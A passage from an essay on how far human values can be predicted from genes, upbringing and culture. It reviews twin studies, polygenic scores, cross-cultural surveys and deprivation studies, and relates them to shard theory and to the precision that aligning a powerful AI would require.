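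The studies found different heritabilities for some values. For achievement, the figure was 47% among the German children but zero among the Australian adults. The two groups differed in age and country, and by Lewontin's argument about norms of reaction, heritability need not be the same in both. The samples were also small, which makes the difference harder to interpret.

A more recent study came closer to measuring what a person would do in a moral dilemma. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, reports that psychologist Timothy Bates analysed Australian twins' answers to questions about two parts of utilitarian ethics. Heritability was 58% for wanting to help everyone impartially and 42% for being willing to harm some people for a greater good. The genetic influences on the two were largely separate, and growing up in the same home made little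 difference to either.

Shared upbringing seems to matter more for religion and some political attitudes. Uzefovsky and colleagues cite a study in which it accounted for 44% of the differences in religious values among adolescents and 37% among the same people as young adults. Kandler, Instinske and Bell analysed 1,440 German twin families in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (2025). Apart from passing on their genes, parents influenced their children's authoritarianism (a preference for obedience and established customs), but had no noticeable influence on whether their children wanted some social groups to rank above others.

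### Whether twin studies overstate heritability

The simple method assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in any way that affects the trait. Critics doubt this, because people often treat identical twins alike and the twins may spend more time together. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlations are 0.45 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of 40%. If more similar treatment accounts for 0.10 of the first correlation, the true heritability is 20%, so a modest error in the assumption can double the estimate.

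Culture can cause a similar mistake in studies of other relatives. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, an essay on the blog The Infinitesimal, discusses a 1979 model in which parents pass on culture as well as genes. If children inherit culture from their parents to the same degree as genes, both produce the same pattern of resemblance in families that stay together. Researchers then need data on adopted children or other separated relatives to tell the effects of culture and genes apart.

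Heritability estimates made directly from DNA are usually lower than estimates from twins, and the gap is especially wide for children's behaviour problems. Part of the gap may come from errors in the twin estimates. But many DNA-based methods miss rare genetic variants, so their estimates can be too low.

Another bias makes twin studies understate heritability. People tend to marry people like themselves. In earlier German data cited in the 2025 study, the correlation between twins' mothers and fathers was 0.45 for authoritarianism. When parents are genetically alike, their fraternal twins share more than half of the genes that vary, while identical twins already share virtually all of them. This makes the two kinds of twins differ less in how similar they are, so the simple method counts some genetic influence as shared upbringing.

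Adoption studies also find genetic influences on many kinds of behaviour, and they don't depend on the assumption that identical and fraternal twins are treated equally. Better methods are therefore unlikely to reduce the estimated heritability of values to zero, although the true figure for any one value could easily be half or twice the published one. This dispute matters less to a forecaster who knows both a person's genes and their home, because moving ten percentage points from genes to shared upbringing doesn't change how much of the variation the two explain together.

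### The ceiling that twins set

That sum is the correlation between identical twins who grew up together. To see why, let F be the part of a person's score that depends on genes and shared upbringing, and suppose that whatever else affects one twin is unrelated to whatever else affects the other. The twins' scores then go together only because both contain F, and

r(identical) = Var(F) / Var(V)

This correlation is the R² of a forecaster who knows F exactly. If it is 0.45, even a complete understanding of the genome and the shared upbringing would explain only 45% of the variance.

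Part of the remaining 55% is measurement error. A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that is not error. If the reliability were 0.75, genes and shared upbringing would explain 0.45/0.75, or 60%, of the variance in the value itself. Even then, the forecaster's typical error would be only about 37% smaller than if they guessed the average for everyone.

Someone who simply guesses one twin's score from the other's will do much worse, because the other twin's score also reflects that twin's own experiences and mistakes on the questionnaire. The R² is then r², which is 0.45², or about 20%. If a person had n identical siblings raised in the same home, a forecaster who used their average score could reach

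R² = n r² / (1 + (n − 1) r)

With ten siblings this comes to 40%, and it approaches 45% as the number of siblings grows. The twin forecast requires no understanding of genes or childhood, and extra siblings improve it only by averaging out their individual quirks.

The reliability of 0.75 is an illustration, but 0.45 is the correlation Kandler and colleagues found for benevolence after adjusting for age and sex. The next table gives their results for all eight values. The middle columns are 100% minus their estimate of unshared influences, and the last column is the correlation squared.

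| Value | Identical-twin correlation | Genes and shared upbringing | Corrected for measurement error | Guess from the other twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.47 | 47% | 62% | 22% |
| Benevolence | 0.45 | 43% | 59% | 20% |
| Power | 0.40 | 42% | 59% | 16% |
| Conformity | 0.39 | 38% | 52% | 15% |
| Self-direction | 0.37 | 44% | 69% | 14% |
| Stimulation | 0.26 | 32% | 46% | 7% |
| Hedonism | 0.26 | 25% | 33% | 7% |
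| Security | 0.19 | 15% | 23% | 4% |

The second column doesn't match the first exactly because their model also used data from parents and fraternal twins.

The calculation assumes that twins do not influence each other. If they copy each other or share friends, their correlation will be higher than a forecaster could reach from genes and home alone. If they try to differ, it will be lower. The figures also apply only to the range of homes in the sample.

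Correcting for measurement error is risky too. In the Australian study, the scale for tradition had a reliability of 0.51 and identical twins correlated at 0.52, so the same correction would give an impossible 102%. Reliability is usually measured by how closely answers to different questions agree, so a short scale that covers several different things may score low even if people would give the same answers next week.

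No correction can fix data from a bad enough questionnaire. In 2016, Smith and colleagues published a twin study on moral foundations, a proposed set of basic moral concerns such as fairness and harm. A reply on the website for psychologist Jonathan Haidt's book The Righteous Mind objected that the first round of data came from an improvised, very short questionnaire, too poor to reveal much about heritability or anything about whether people's moral concerns stay the same.

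Better measurement can raise the limit a great deal, so 60% doesn't apply to every prediction of what people care about. An earlier German study, cited by the 2025 one, combined people's own answers with ratings by people who knew them. After correction for error, identical twins correlated at 0.88 for authoritarianism and 0.66 for wanting some groups to rank above others. Predictions from a full record of one child's life could also exceed 60%, because the record would include the friendships and illnesses that the other twin didn't have.

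### What a DNA test can predict

The ceiling assumes a forecaster who understands everything the genome does. Real forecasters have only polygenic scores, like the one for IQ that Turkheimer discusses. The best ones in the behavioural sciences predict education and intelligence, according to the 2023 review *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics*. A 2013 score for years of education, based on more than 100,000 people, explained 2% of the variance. *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families* (Okbay, Wu and colleagues, 2022) raised this to 12–16% with data from about 3 million people. Adjusting for the parents' scores removed about half of the new score's association with education, so it predicts education partly because it is correlated with the family a child grows up in.

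Scores for traits closer to values predict less. *Genetic Predisposition and Infidelity*, a 2026 review, cites a score for the number of sexual partners a person has had. The score, based on data from about 370,000 people, explained around 0.8% of the variance, so using it reduces the typical prediction error by less than half a percent. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) compared people's priorities among Schwartz's values with a score built to predict how prone people are to worry and low moods. The score was related to priorities across the whole set of values, in a pattern that fits Schwartz's theory of which values conflict. This is evidence that some of the same genes affect temperament and values, but it doesn't usefully predict what a particular baby will care about.

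### Identical animals in identical tanks

Experiments on animals suggest that recording each child's experiences more carefully would still leave some of the remaining differences unexplained. The Amazon molly is a small fish that reproduces by cloning, so a mother's young are genetically identical. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) separated young mollies at birth and raised them alone in tanks that were as alike as possible. The fish still developed stable differences in behaviour. Mollies that grew up with companions for part of the time differed by about as much.

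In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski and colleagues (2022) tracked mollies continuously for their first ten weeks. The fish already behaved differently from one another on the first day, and a fish's behaviour that day helped predict its behaviour ten weeks later. The differences grew over time. The tanks can't have caused the first-day differences, which may have come from chance events during development or from slight differences in what each fish received from its mother before birth.

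Freund and colleagues (2013), in *Emergence of Individuality in Genetically Identical Mice*, put 40 genetically identical mice into one large enclosure and tracked their movements for three months. Some mice came to explore far more of the enclosure than others, and those mice grew more new cells in a brain region involved in memory. Because the mice used the same enclosure differently, each in effect made its own surroundings.

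Swimming and exploring are not values, and nobody knows how much of the difference between human twins starts in this way. But the experiments show that individuals with the same genes and planned surroundings can still differ, and that watching an individual for a while can improve a forecast. A forecast based on genome and tank was the same for every molly, but a day of watching distinguished one from another, much as the first ten afternoons did for the girl choosing between chess and football.

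### Forecasting how lives turn out

Researchers have followed some children for much longer than a day and then tested how well anyone could predict life outcomes, such as school grades and births, rather than values. Outcomes depend on employers, teachers, partners and luck, so they may be harder to predict than a person's values. The tests are still useful because they had independent judges and the forecasters could not see the outcomes.

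The best-known test of such predictions is the Fragile Families Challenge (Salganik et al., 2020). Hundreds of researchers received data on thousands of American families from a child's birth to age nine, and used them to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best R² was about 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. It was at most about 0.06 for the other four outcomes, which included grit, measured by the child's own report of how much they persevere. An R² of 0.19 means the typical error is 10% smaller than it would be if researchers guessed the average for every child. The winning models did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables chosen by an expert.

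To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children's grades had been much better or worse than predicted. They divide the average squared error into two parts. If Y is the outcome, X the information about a child and f(X) the forecast, then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y|X])²]

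The first part, irreducible error, exists because children with the same X turn out differently. The second, learning error, exists because the forecaster doesn't know the true average outcome for those children.

The interviews contain many examples of the first kind. Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died after the last survey used for the forecasts, and she later dropped out of school. Charles spent one term taking his online classes in the basement, where he played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15, and it recovered after his mother sent him back upstairs. Hennessey said in the survey at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest answer available, and it didn't show that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. Her grade average was 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71.

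A longer questionnaire might have revealed more about Hennessey's home, but it would have made the second part of the error harder to reduce. The data already contained 12,942 pieces of information about each family. Even if each were only a yes or a no, they could combine in more ways than there are atoms in the universe, and the researchers had only 2,121 families to learn from. Lundberg and colleagues therefore expect low accuracy to be normal for forecasts of this kind, although they studied only one outcome in detail.

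Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues tested whether the challenge had happened to pick outcomes that were hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (October 2026), they trained up to 15,160 models to predict each of 484 outcomes for the same families. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Its R² was typically only 0.01 higher than that of a formula with a single variable. The most predictable outcomes included the young person's height, with an R² of 0.62, and whether the parents were married to each other, with 0.63.

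Combined scores were somewhat easier to predict than other outcomes, with a median R² of 0.06 rather than 0.02. Cantrell and colleagues had expected this, because the accidents that affect single answers partly cancel out when the answers are added together. Coarse descriptions of values may be easier to predict for the same reason, but the advantage here was small.

These studies had too few families to settle whether much more data would help. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) tested this in the Netherlands, where 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child within three years. The two datasets were a detailed survey of about 1,400 people and the official records of about 6 million. Sivak and colleagues scored the forecasts with F1, which is 1 only if a forecast identifies everyone who has a child and nobody else. The best score was 0.76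 with the survey and 0.59 with the records. Part of the gap arose because the share of people who had children differed between the two groups, but forecasts from the records were still no better after Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this.

The survey asked people whether and when they wanted children. A forecast based only on those answers scored 0.64, while one based on facts such as age, education and whether they had a partner scored 0.25. What people said they wanted therefore predicted what they would do much better than their circumstances did. This is encouraging for predicting behaviour from values, but it doesn't help predict the values themselves.

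Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error was due to chance. They simulated people whose outcomes depended only on age, partnership, intentions and luck, including whether a couple conceives in a given month, whether a pregnancy lasts and whether contraception fails. The best possible score was about 0.86 to 0.94 for the survey and 0.88 to 0.96 for the records, depending mainly on how many births come from failed contraception. Luck in reproduction could therefore explain between a quarter and somewhat more than half of the survey's shortfall from a perfect score, and a smaller part of the records' shortfall. The rest comes from imperfect data and methods, or from other kinds of luck. This calculation relies on known odds, such as the monthly odds of conceiving. No one can do the same for values yet, because nobody knows how likely a chance event, such as a conversation on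 a school bus, is to change what a teenager cares about.

### Miller's objection to shard theory

In his 2022 essay *The heritability of human values*, Geoffrey Miller objects that a theory in which people learn their values through crude inborn rewards can't easily explain the results of twin studies. If he is right, Pope and Turner are wrong about human development, and a trainer who relied on their theory would be copying a process that doesn't exist.

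The main reply is that heritability concerns differences between people, while shard theory concerns how each person comes to have values. Suppose a group of girls can play chess or football, and genes make chess twice as rewarding for half of them and football twice as rewarding for the other half. In the long run, nearly every girl will spend nearly all her afternoons on the game her genes favour. The heritability of a love of chess will be close to 100%, although every girl learned her preference. If all the girls had the same genes, heritability would be zero, but they would still learn their preferences in the same way.

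Genes can also produce a trait directly without making it heritable in this sense. Nearly everyone is born with two legs, and most people who are missing a leg lost it through injury or illness. The number of legs therefore has a heritability close to zero, even though genes direct the growth of legs. An inborn love of one's children that was equally strong in everyone would also have a heritability of zero.

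The heritability of values does not necessarily fall as people gain experience. In a study of religious values cited by Uzefovsky and colleagues, it rose from 29% in adolescence to 41% in young adulthood. Kandler and colleagues expected a similar rise in political attitudes between the ages of about 15 and 27, but found no significant change in their 2025 study. Both results are consistent with people learning their values from experience. Older children have more freedom to choose their friends and hobbies, so a small inborn preference can lead to more and more experiences that strengthen it.

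Miller's evidence rules out a version of shard theory in which everyone has the same reward circuitry and the same way of learning, and only experience differs. Pope and Turner don't need that version, because they can say that genes make some people enjoy company or novelty more than others, and that people learn different values as a result. Similarly, Uzefovsky and colleagues suggest that the value people place on excitement may reflect an inborn need for stimulation.

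Researchers could check this by measuring how strongly infant twins respond to new toys and faces, then asking about their values 20 years later. If shard theory is right, most of the genetic differences in how much they value adventure should trace back to early differences in what they enjoyed or how quickly they learned. If specific values turned out to be highly heritable but unrelated to those early differences, Miller's objection would be much harder to answer.

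## What people value in common, and how that changes with surroundings

Twin studies estimate what makes people differ, so they can miss whatever nearly everyone cares about. Belrose's imaginary anthropologist predicted that empathy, parental care and the desire for revenge would last, and these are shared values of this kind. No surveys go back 100,000 years, but researchers can compare people who grew up in very different societies to see whether they care about the same things.

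### A common ranking

Much of the evidence comes from surveys based on Schwartz's list of ten values. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) combined surveys from 63 countries. Participants rated more than 50 values, such as honesty and wealth, as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to their principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz and Bardi averaged these ratings to score each of the ten broader values. They had roughly representative samples of adults from 13 countries, and larger collections of schoolteachers from 56 countries and students from 54.

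Benevolence came first and power last in all three groups. Self-direction (thinking and acting independently) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) came close behind benevolence. Security, conformity and achievement were in the middle.

An average can hide a lot of disagreement, so Schwartz and Bardi compared each country's ten scores with the average of the other countries. The correlation averaged 0.92 across the 13 adult samples, and the lowest was 0.80, for Chile. It averaged 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. A forecaster who knew the scores in a dozen countries could have predicted them quite accurately in most of the rest. This is a coarse prediction about populations, but it works across many religions, income levels and political systems. It may not work everywhere, since the teachers and students had all spent years at school and none of the samples came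 from hunter-gatherers.

The common ranking of values does not hold everywhere. In every sample of black African teachers or students, the average person put conformity first and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the African results reflect the households these people grew up in, which had more than ten members on average, often from several generations, and little privacy. Such households run smoothly only if people follow the rules. Schwartz and Bardi thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and answers in a few of the samples were unreliable, so it is only a hypothesis. But others could test its prediction that, within one African country, people from small households put conformity lower than people from large ones.

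Countries might also agree because they copy each other. If neighbours copied each other, a country should resemble its own region more than the world. Outside Africa, the correlations within regions were only about 0.01 higher. This doesn't rule out copying on a global scale, for example through schools and missionaries. Schwartz and Bardi think the ranking reflects what any society needs to function. Above all, people have to cooperate with those close to them. They also have to do productive work and be able to satisfy some of their own desires.

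*Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) tested this agreement on three datasets, the largest covering about 85,000 people in 62 countries, and found more consensus than disagreement between countries. Only conformity varied as one would expect if each culture taught its own version of the value. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports that these results imply a person's country explains on average only 2–12% of the differences between individuals. This share is an R², so knowing a stranger's nationality can reduce the typical error in guessing one of their value scores by 1–6%. Some of the remaining variation comes from careless answers, so nationality probably explains a somewhat larger share of the differences in the values themselves.

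Most of the variation therefore lies between people in the same country. This is consistent with the ranking that most countries share, because a ranking can hold for most people in every country even when individuals differ a great deal. Suppose that people in every country rate benevolence 2 points above power on average, and that this gap varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 91% of people will rate benevolence higher.

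Individuals also change their answers. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* analysed the answers of 10,860 people over 11 years. Lasting differences between people accounted for 45% of the variance in hedonism, 49% in benevolence and 59% in conformity. The rest came from changes in each person's answers between surveys. Adults' benevolence scores from two surveys would therefore correlate at about 0.49, slightly above the 0.45 that Kandler and colleagues found for identical twins aged 7 to 11. The comparison is rough because the studies used different questionnaires and age groups, but it suggests that much of what twin researchers attribute to unshared surroundings may be passing moods and careless answers rather than lasting values.

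### From a value to an act

Two people can agree that a value matters and disagree about what it requires. Hanel and colleagues describe earlier research finding that Turkish people valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported equality between men and women less. In most European countries, people who cared more about equality in general also cared more about equality between the sexes, but in Turkey the association was slightly negative. A forecaster who knew only how highly a Turkish man rated equality could easily have guessed wrongly whether he thought his wife should have the same rights as him.

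Hanel and colleagues expected differences like this to be common. They asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values mattered and what people did in them. Each person covered four of 23 values. Only a few differences between countries were large. For example, 62% of the Brazilians who wrote about protecting the environment mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3% of the Indians. But answers within each country varied so much that it was rare for even half the people to mention the same act, and this never happened in India. The Indian answers were hard to interpret, possibly because the students had to write in English.

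Hanel and colleagues then gave 138 acts to new groups of Brazilian and British students and asked which of six values each act served. The Brazilians picked the intended value clearly more often than any other for 94 acts, and the British did so for 110 of the 137 they saw. The two groups differed sharply on only five acts. For instance, most Brazilians matched "living your own life and not following the crowd" to self-discipline, while most of the British matched it to freedom.

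The students could recognise an act as an example of a value even when they wouldn't have thought of it themselves. This is further evidence that people, or at least students in these countries, share coarse values. But it is much harder to predict which act a value will lead to, and knowing the person's country usually doesn't help much. Someone who cares about the environment might recycle, stop flying, or just put their litter in the bin.

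### Who counts

Schwartz's benevolence covers only the people one is close to. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) surveyed about 64,000 people in 60 countries to measure how far concern extends beyond them. Participants divided a hypothetical $1,000, or a similar amount in local money, between two people with the same standard of living. One was closer to them, such as a relative, a neighbour or someone of the same religion, and the other was a stranger from their country. In a further question, they divided the money between a stranger from their own country and one from anywhere in the world.

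People favoured their families more than any other group in 55 of the 60 countries. When splitting money between a closer and a more distant person, participants gave the more distant person 37% on average. About 27% of participants always split the money equally, and 6% always gave all of it to the closer person. Asking people what was morally right instead of what they would do made almost no difference, so many of those who favoured their families seem to have thought that they should. The average share for the more distant person ranged from 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia, but country explained only 8.4% of the variance between individuals.

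Cappelen and colleagues also predicted, before seeing the data and based on earlier studies from rich Western countries, that women, younger people, graduates and people in cities would treat close and distant people more equally. The predictions about age and sex were right in both rich and poor countries, although men gave the more distant person only about two percentage points less than women did. The predictions about graduates and cities were right in rich Western countries but wrong in poorer ones, where both groups favoured people close to them slightly more than other people did. These predictions were based on past cases, and collecting more data in the West could not have shown their limits.

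People's moral concern shows similar patterns. Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *Moral expansiveness around the world*, asked students at 41 universities to place 30 beings and things, from relatives to villains, animals and plants, inside or outside circles representing their moral concern. Differences between countries accounted for only about 4% of the variation in total scores. Students who trusted other people less extended their moral concern less widely, though the survey can't show whether distrust was the cause.

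*People Who Identify with All of Humanity* reports four studies of Chinese participants, who tended to place family and close friends at the centre of their moral concern, fellow citizens further out, foreigners and stigmatised groups at the edge, and murderers outside it. How steeply concern falls with distance also varies with politics. In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) found that liberals felt more concern for friends relative to family than conservatives did.

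The order in which people care about others is much easier to predict than how much they care about those who come last. Nearly any society will contain people who put their families before strangers, but when someone divides money with a stranger, whether the stranger gets a fifth or half depends on who is dividing it. A mind built to care about others as people usually do would probably care most about whoever is closest to it.

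### Which religion, and how much of it

We can predict with some confidence that a child born to devout Catholics in a Polish village will call herself a Catholic at ten, but it is much harder to predict whether she will still go to Mass at forty. Twin and adoption studies suggest that different information helps predict each outcome.

In *Understanding Biological and Social Influences on Religious Affiliation, Attitudes, and Behaviors* (1999), D'Onofrio, Eaves and colleagues reviewed the twin research and concluded that people get their religious affiliation mainly through culture. Genes have little effect on whether someone becomes a Baptist or a Hindu.

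Adult religiousness is partly heritable. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religiousness* (Koenig, McGue and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 169 identical and 104 fraternal pairs of adult male twins from Minnesota about how religious they were and how religious they had been while growing up. Genetic differences accounted for 12% of the variation in childhood and 44% in adulthood, while the share for upbringing fell from 56% to 18%. The childhood figures rely on memory, and twins may remember their childhood religiousness as more alike than it was. Waller and colleagues (1990), who included identical twins raised in separate homes, also estimated that genes accounted for about half of the differences in adults' religious interests and attitudes.

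Someone who knew only where a child lives could make a good guess at the child's religion but a poor one at how devout the child will be in middle age. Someone who knew only the child's genome, and could fully understand it, could predict a little about devoutness but not which god the child will worship. Genes must therefore affect devoutness through something less specific than a creed, perhaps a liking for ritual or a respect for authority, while the child's surroundings supply the specific beliefs.

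Both forecasts also depend on the period. About one in twenty American adults had no religion in the early 1970s, and more than one in four had none by the early 2020s. Americans' genes barely changed over that time, so even a perfect twin study from 1975 would not have predicted this rise.

### Children without a family

The societies in these surveys differ in many ways, but nearly everyone in them grew up with adults who looked after them. To test whether ordinary human concern depends on such care, researchers would need to study children who grew up without it, and nobody could ethically arrange that. Romania's communist government, which fell in December 1989, had left more than 100,000 children in institutions, many with little food, conversation or affection.

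The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 Romanian children, most of them from these institutions, who were adopted by British families before the age of about three and a half. It compared them with 52 children born in Britain and adopted before six months of age. Most of the institutional children had entered as young babies and left after the government fell, so the length of their stay depended mainly on how old they were when it fell, rather than on how healthy or charming they were.

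*Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) reports how the children turned out as young adults. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution were much like the British adoptees, but those who had spent longer had more lasting problems, including inattention, autism-like difficulties, and disinhibited social engagement, or being too friendly with strangers. A young child with this problem may walk off with someone she has just met. Many had low test scores as children, which had mostly recovered by adulthood, but the social problems often persisted. About one in five of those who had spent more than six months in an institution showed none of these problems at any age.

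In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers studied 136 children aged 6 to 31 months who lived in institutions, and randomly assigned half of them to foster families whom the project trained and paid. The others stayed in the usual care, although many later left the institutions too. At three and a half, 49% of the foster group had a secure attachment to their caregiver, compared with 18% of the usual-care group and 65% of local children who had never lived in an institution. The results were better for children who moved before the age of two. Because the assignment was random, this is strong evidence that having a family caused the higher rate of secure attachment in the foster group.

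Humphreys and colleagues (2015) later measured callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt and indifference to other people's feelings, when the Bucharest children were about 12. Children with a history of institutional care scored higher than other local children. Among boys, those in the foster group scored lower than those in the usual-care group, but girls showed no such difference. These scores, which were based on adults' reports, are the closest these projects come to measuring whether children care about others.

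The broad prediction that children will grow to love particular people therefore depends on somebody looking after them, preferably from the first months of life. On Lewontin's graph, the line seems fairly flat across the homes that most families provide and drops steeply outside that range. Twin studies could not have found the drop, because almost every twin in them had a family. No single threshold applies to every child, since some did well after years of deprivation and some continued to struggle with loving adoptive parents.

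### People who care very little

Some people grow up in ordinary homes and still care very little about others. People with marked psychopathic traits feel little guilt or empathy and readily manipulate those around them. Estimates of how common these traits are depend on the test. Coid, Yang and colleagues (2009) assessed 638 adults in British households and found that 0.6% scored above the cut-off for possible psychopathy. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 15 studies and estimated a prevalence of 4.5%. The estimate fell to 1.2% for studies that used the most respected test, in which a trained assessor interviews the person and checks official records.

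A forecaster who predicts that an adult will care about at least some other people will therefore be right at least 95% of the time, and perhaps more than 99%. As in the hypothetical town, the forecaster still can't tell from this prediction who the exceptions are.

The exceptions may matter disproportionately because they are spread unevenly. Sanz-García and colleagues found that these traits were more common in samples from companies and other organisations than among students or the general public. If people with these traits seek authority more often, or are better at getting it, predictions based on the average person will be too favourable when applied to the people in charge.

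### Values across generations

The ways children's values differ from their parents' can follow a pattern. In 1971, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people who had grown up in peace and prosperity would care less about economic security than their parents did and more about freedom and self-expression. If so, the balance in Western Europe should shift as older generations died. In surveys from around that time, people who put security first outnumbered those who put self-expression first by about four to one. Inglehart reported in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* that the two groups were roughly equal by 2006.

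Inglehart published his forecast before the outcome, which makes it better evidence than most theories of human values have. The forecast was coarse, concerned whole populations, and depended on continuing prosperity. It also drew on surveys that already showed a gap between young and old.

More specific attitudes can change in ways very few people expect. Gallup polls found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. A forecaster in 1958 could safely have predicted that Americans would still care about marriage, but could not have used earlier surveys to predict which marriages they would find acceptable.

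*Worldwide divergence of values* reports that people's answers to 40 survey questions in 76 countries grew less alike between countries from 1981 to 2022, even though rising wealth and shared films might be expected to make countries more similar. Countries moved furthest apart on tolerance and openness, mainly because rich Western countries drew away from the rest, while neighbouring countries became more alike. The surveys may have missed some groups, such as indigenous peoples, and another set of questions might give a different result.

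Countries' values can diverge even when they change in the same direction. If approval of divorce rises from 30% to 80% in one country and from 20% to 35% in another, both have become more tolerant, but the gap between them has grown from 10 points to 45. The political scientist Christian Welzel found that support for personal freedom and equal opportunity rose in nearly every country with enough data, but faster in some than in others. The direction of change may therefore be easier to predict than its speed.

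The divergence can also be reconciled with Schwartz's common ranking, because Schwartz's questions were more general. Schwartz asked how important it is to be helpful or honest, while the questions on tolerance concern specific matters, such as whether homosexuality can ever be justified. People in two countries can go on valuing helpfulness equally while their views on homosexuality move far apart.

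In *Cultural Incentive Learning*, Rigoli and Lennon (2025) try to explain why values follow changes in society but lag behind them. Like Pope and Turner, they start from inborn rewards, which they assume are the same everywhere, and suggest that people learn to value whatever regularly comes with those rewards. In one experiment they describe, rats learned that a visual signal came before sugar water. After the experimenters put them off the sugar by making them ill, the rats still pressed a lever that produced only the signal, so they had come to want the signal for its own sake. Similarly, a medieval serf who is punished by his lord for disobedience, or hears of others being punished, may come to value obedience itself.

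People also take on the wants of those around them. In another experiment, three- to five-year-olds worked harder for a plastic disc only after they had seen other children receive one. Rigoli and Lennon propose that when society changes, new rewards and punishments push values in a new direction, while imitation of others holds them back. They present no new data to support the theory, and they deliberately leave open what counts as a change in the structure of society. To use the theory to predict how fast a particular country's values will change, a forecaster would have to define such a change and specify how strong each effect is.

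### What people say and what they do

Schwartz and Bardi acknowledged that the answers to their questionnaire might be "lip-service". They replied that scores correlate as expected with how people vote, what they buy, and what jobs they choose, and that people who like to present themselves well do not give systematically different answers. This is good evidence that the answers mean something, but a questionnaire can correlate with behaviour and still predict it poorly. In Cappelen and colleagues' survey, people who split the money equally were only 6 percentage points more likely to have recently helped a stranger than people who gave it all to those closer to them. The participants also had nothing of their own to lose, so their answers show whom they would favour but not how much they would give up.

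How closely values match behaviour may depend on the surroundings. *Cultures and Persons* describes a comparison of 49 countries in which national values were more strongly related to helpful behaviour where social norms were loose than where they were strict. If everyone has to help with the harvest, we can learn little about who cares about others from seeing who helps.

It is useful to watch people who don't know they are in a study. In *Civic Honesty around the Globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other public places in 40 countries. In 38 of them, staff were more likely to email the owner if the wallet contained money. The economists and members of the public the researchers asked had expected the opposite. The share of staff who sent an email ranged from less than a quarter to more than 70% across countries.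 Some of that gap may reflect office habits, since researchers who later repeated the test in China found that staff often kept a wallet safe without writing to anyone.

No one in these studies had much power over anybody else, so the people who rated power as unimportant had never had to give much up. Most people are honest and helpful partly because they need others' cooperation, and others can shame them, leave them or call the police. If Schwartz and Bardi are right that benevolence ranks so high because groups can't function without cooperation, the ranking might not hold for someone who no longer needed the group.

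Small experiments suggest that this worry is reasonable. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015), some participants decided how much money they and their followers would receive. Leaders with more followers and more options were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. The more honest leaders did this less at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. The sums were small and the followers were strangers, so the experiment can't establish whether a kind person would become a cruel president, and that person's answers to a questionnaire can't rule it out.

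*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay on aligning AI, argues that evolved moral intuitions rank only some outcomes. People clearly object to killing everyone, and they favour fairness, but their intuitions become hard to predict in situations far from those in which they evolved. Having nearly unlimited power is one such situation. The broad pattern of shared values might survive it, as parental love survived the move to cities, but a survey of people who have to get along with their neighbours can't show whether it would.

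### How to find the edges

Researchers could reduce some of this uncertainty by studying people whose surroundings changed by chance. New Zealand has used a lottery to choose among Tongans who apply to move there. Researchers could follow the children of winners and losers for 20 years and compare what they come to care about. To test whether values can be predicted, other researchers would have to write down beforehand which values should differ and by how much. If the two groups of children ended up equally attached to their families but with different views on obedience or religion, that would show that the coarse regularity covers family attachment but not those views.

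The children in the Romanian studies are now adults, and many have partners or children of their own. Researchers could also observe how much time and money they give to the people close to them, and whether they help a stranger when nobody seems to be watching, instead of asking them how caring they are. Similar tests in hunter-gatherer and other small societies would show whether the common ranking depends on schools, wages and police.

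Power is the hardest condition to study, because most people who have it wanted it. Hereditary monarchs are a partial exception, so historians could compare rulers who inherited nearly absolute power with siblings who grew up in the same palace and never ruled. Independent readers could use letters and household accounts to judge how each treated people who could do nothing for them. Today, researchers could measure the values of thousands of candidates for public office, then compare how narrow winners and narrow losers behaved over the next ten years. Narrow wins are largely a matter of luck, so a growing difference between the two groups would show how power affects people, at least up to the amount of power that a mayor or a minister has.

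## How precise and how reliable a prediction a safe AI would need

If such studies showed that nearly everyone goes on caring about family and friends, even when they have great power over others, the two sides would still disagree about how much detail the makers of a powerful AI must get right. Even a forecast with all the necessary detail might not be certain enough.

### Leaving out one value

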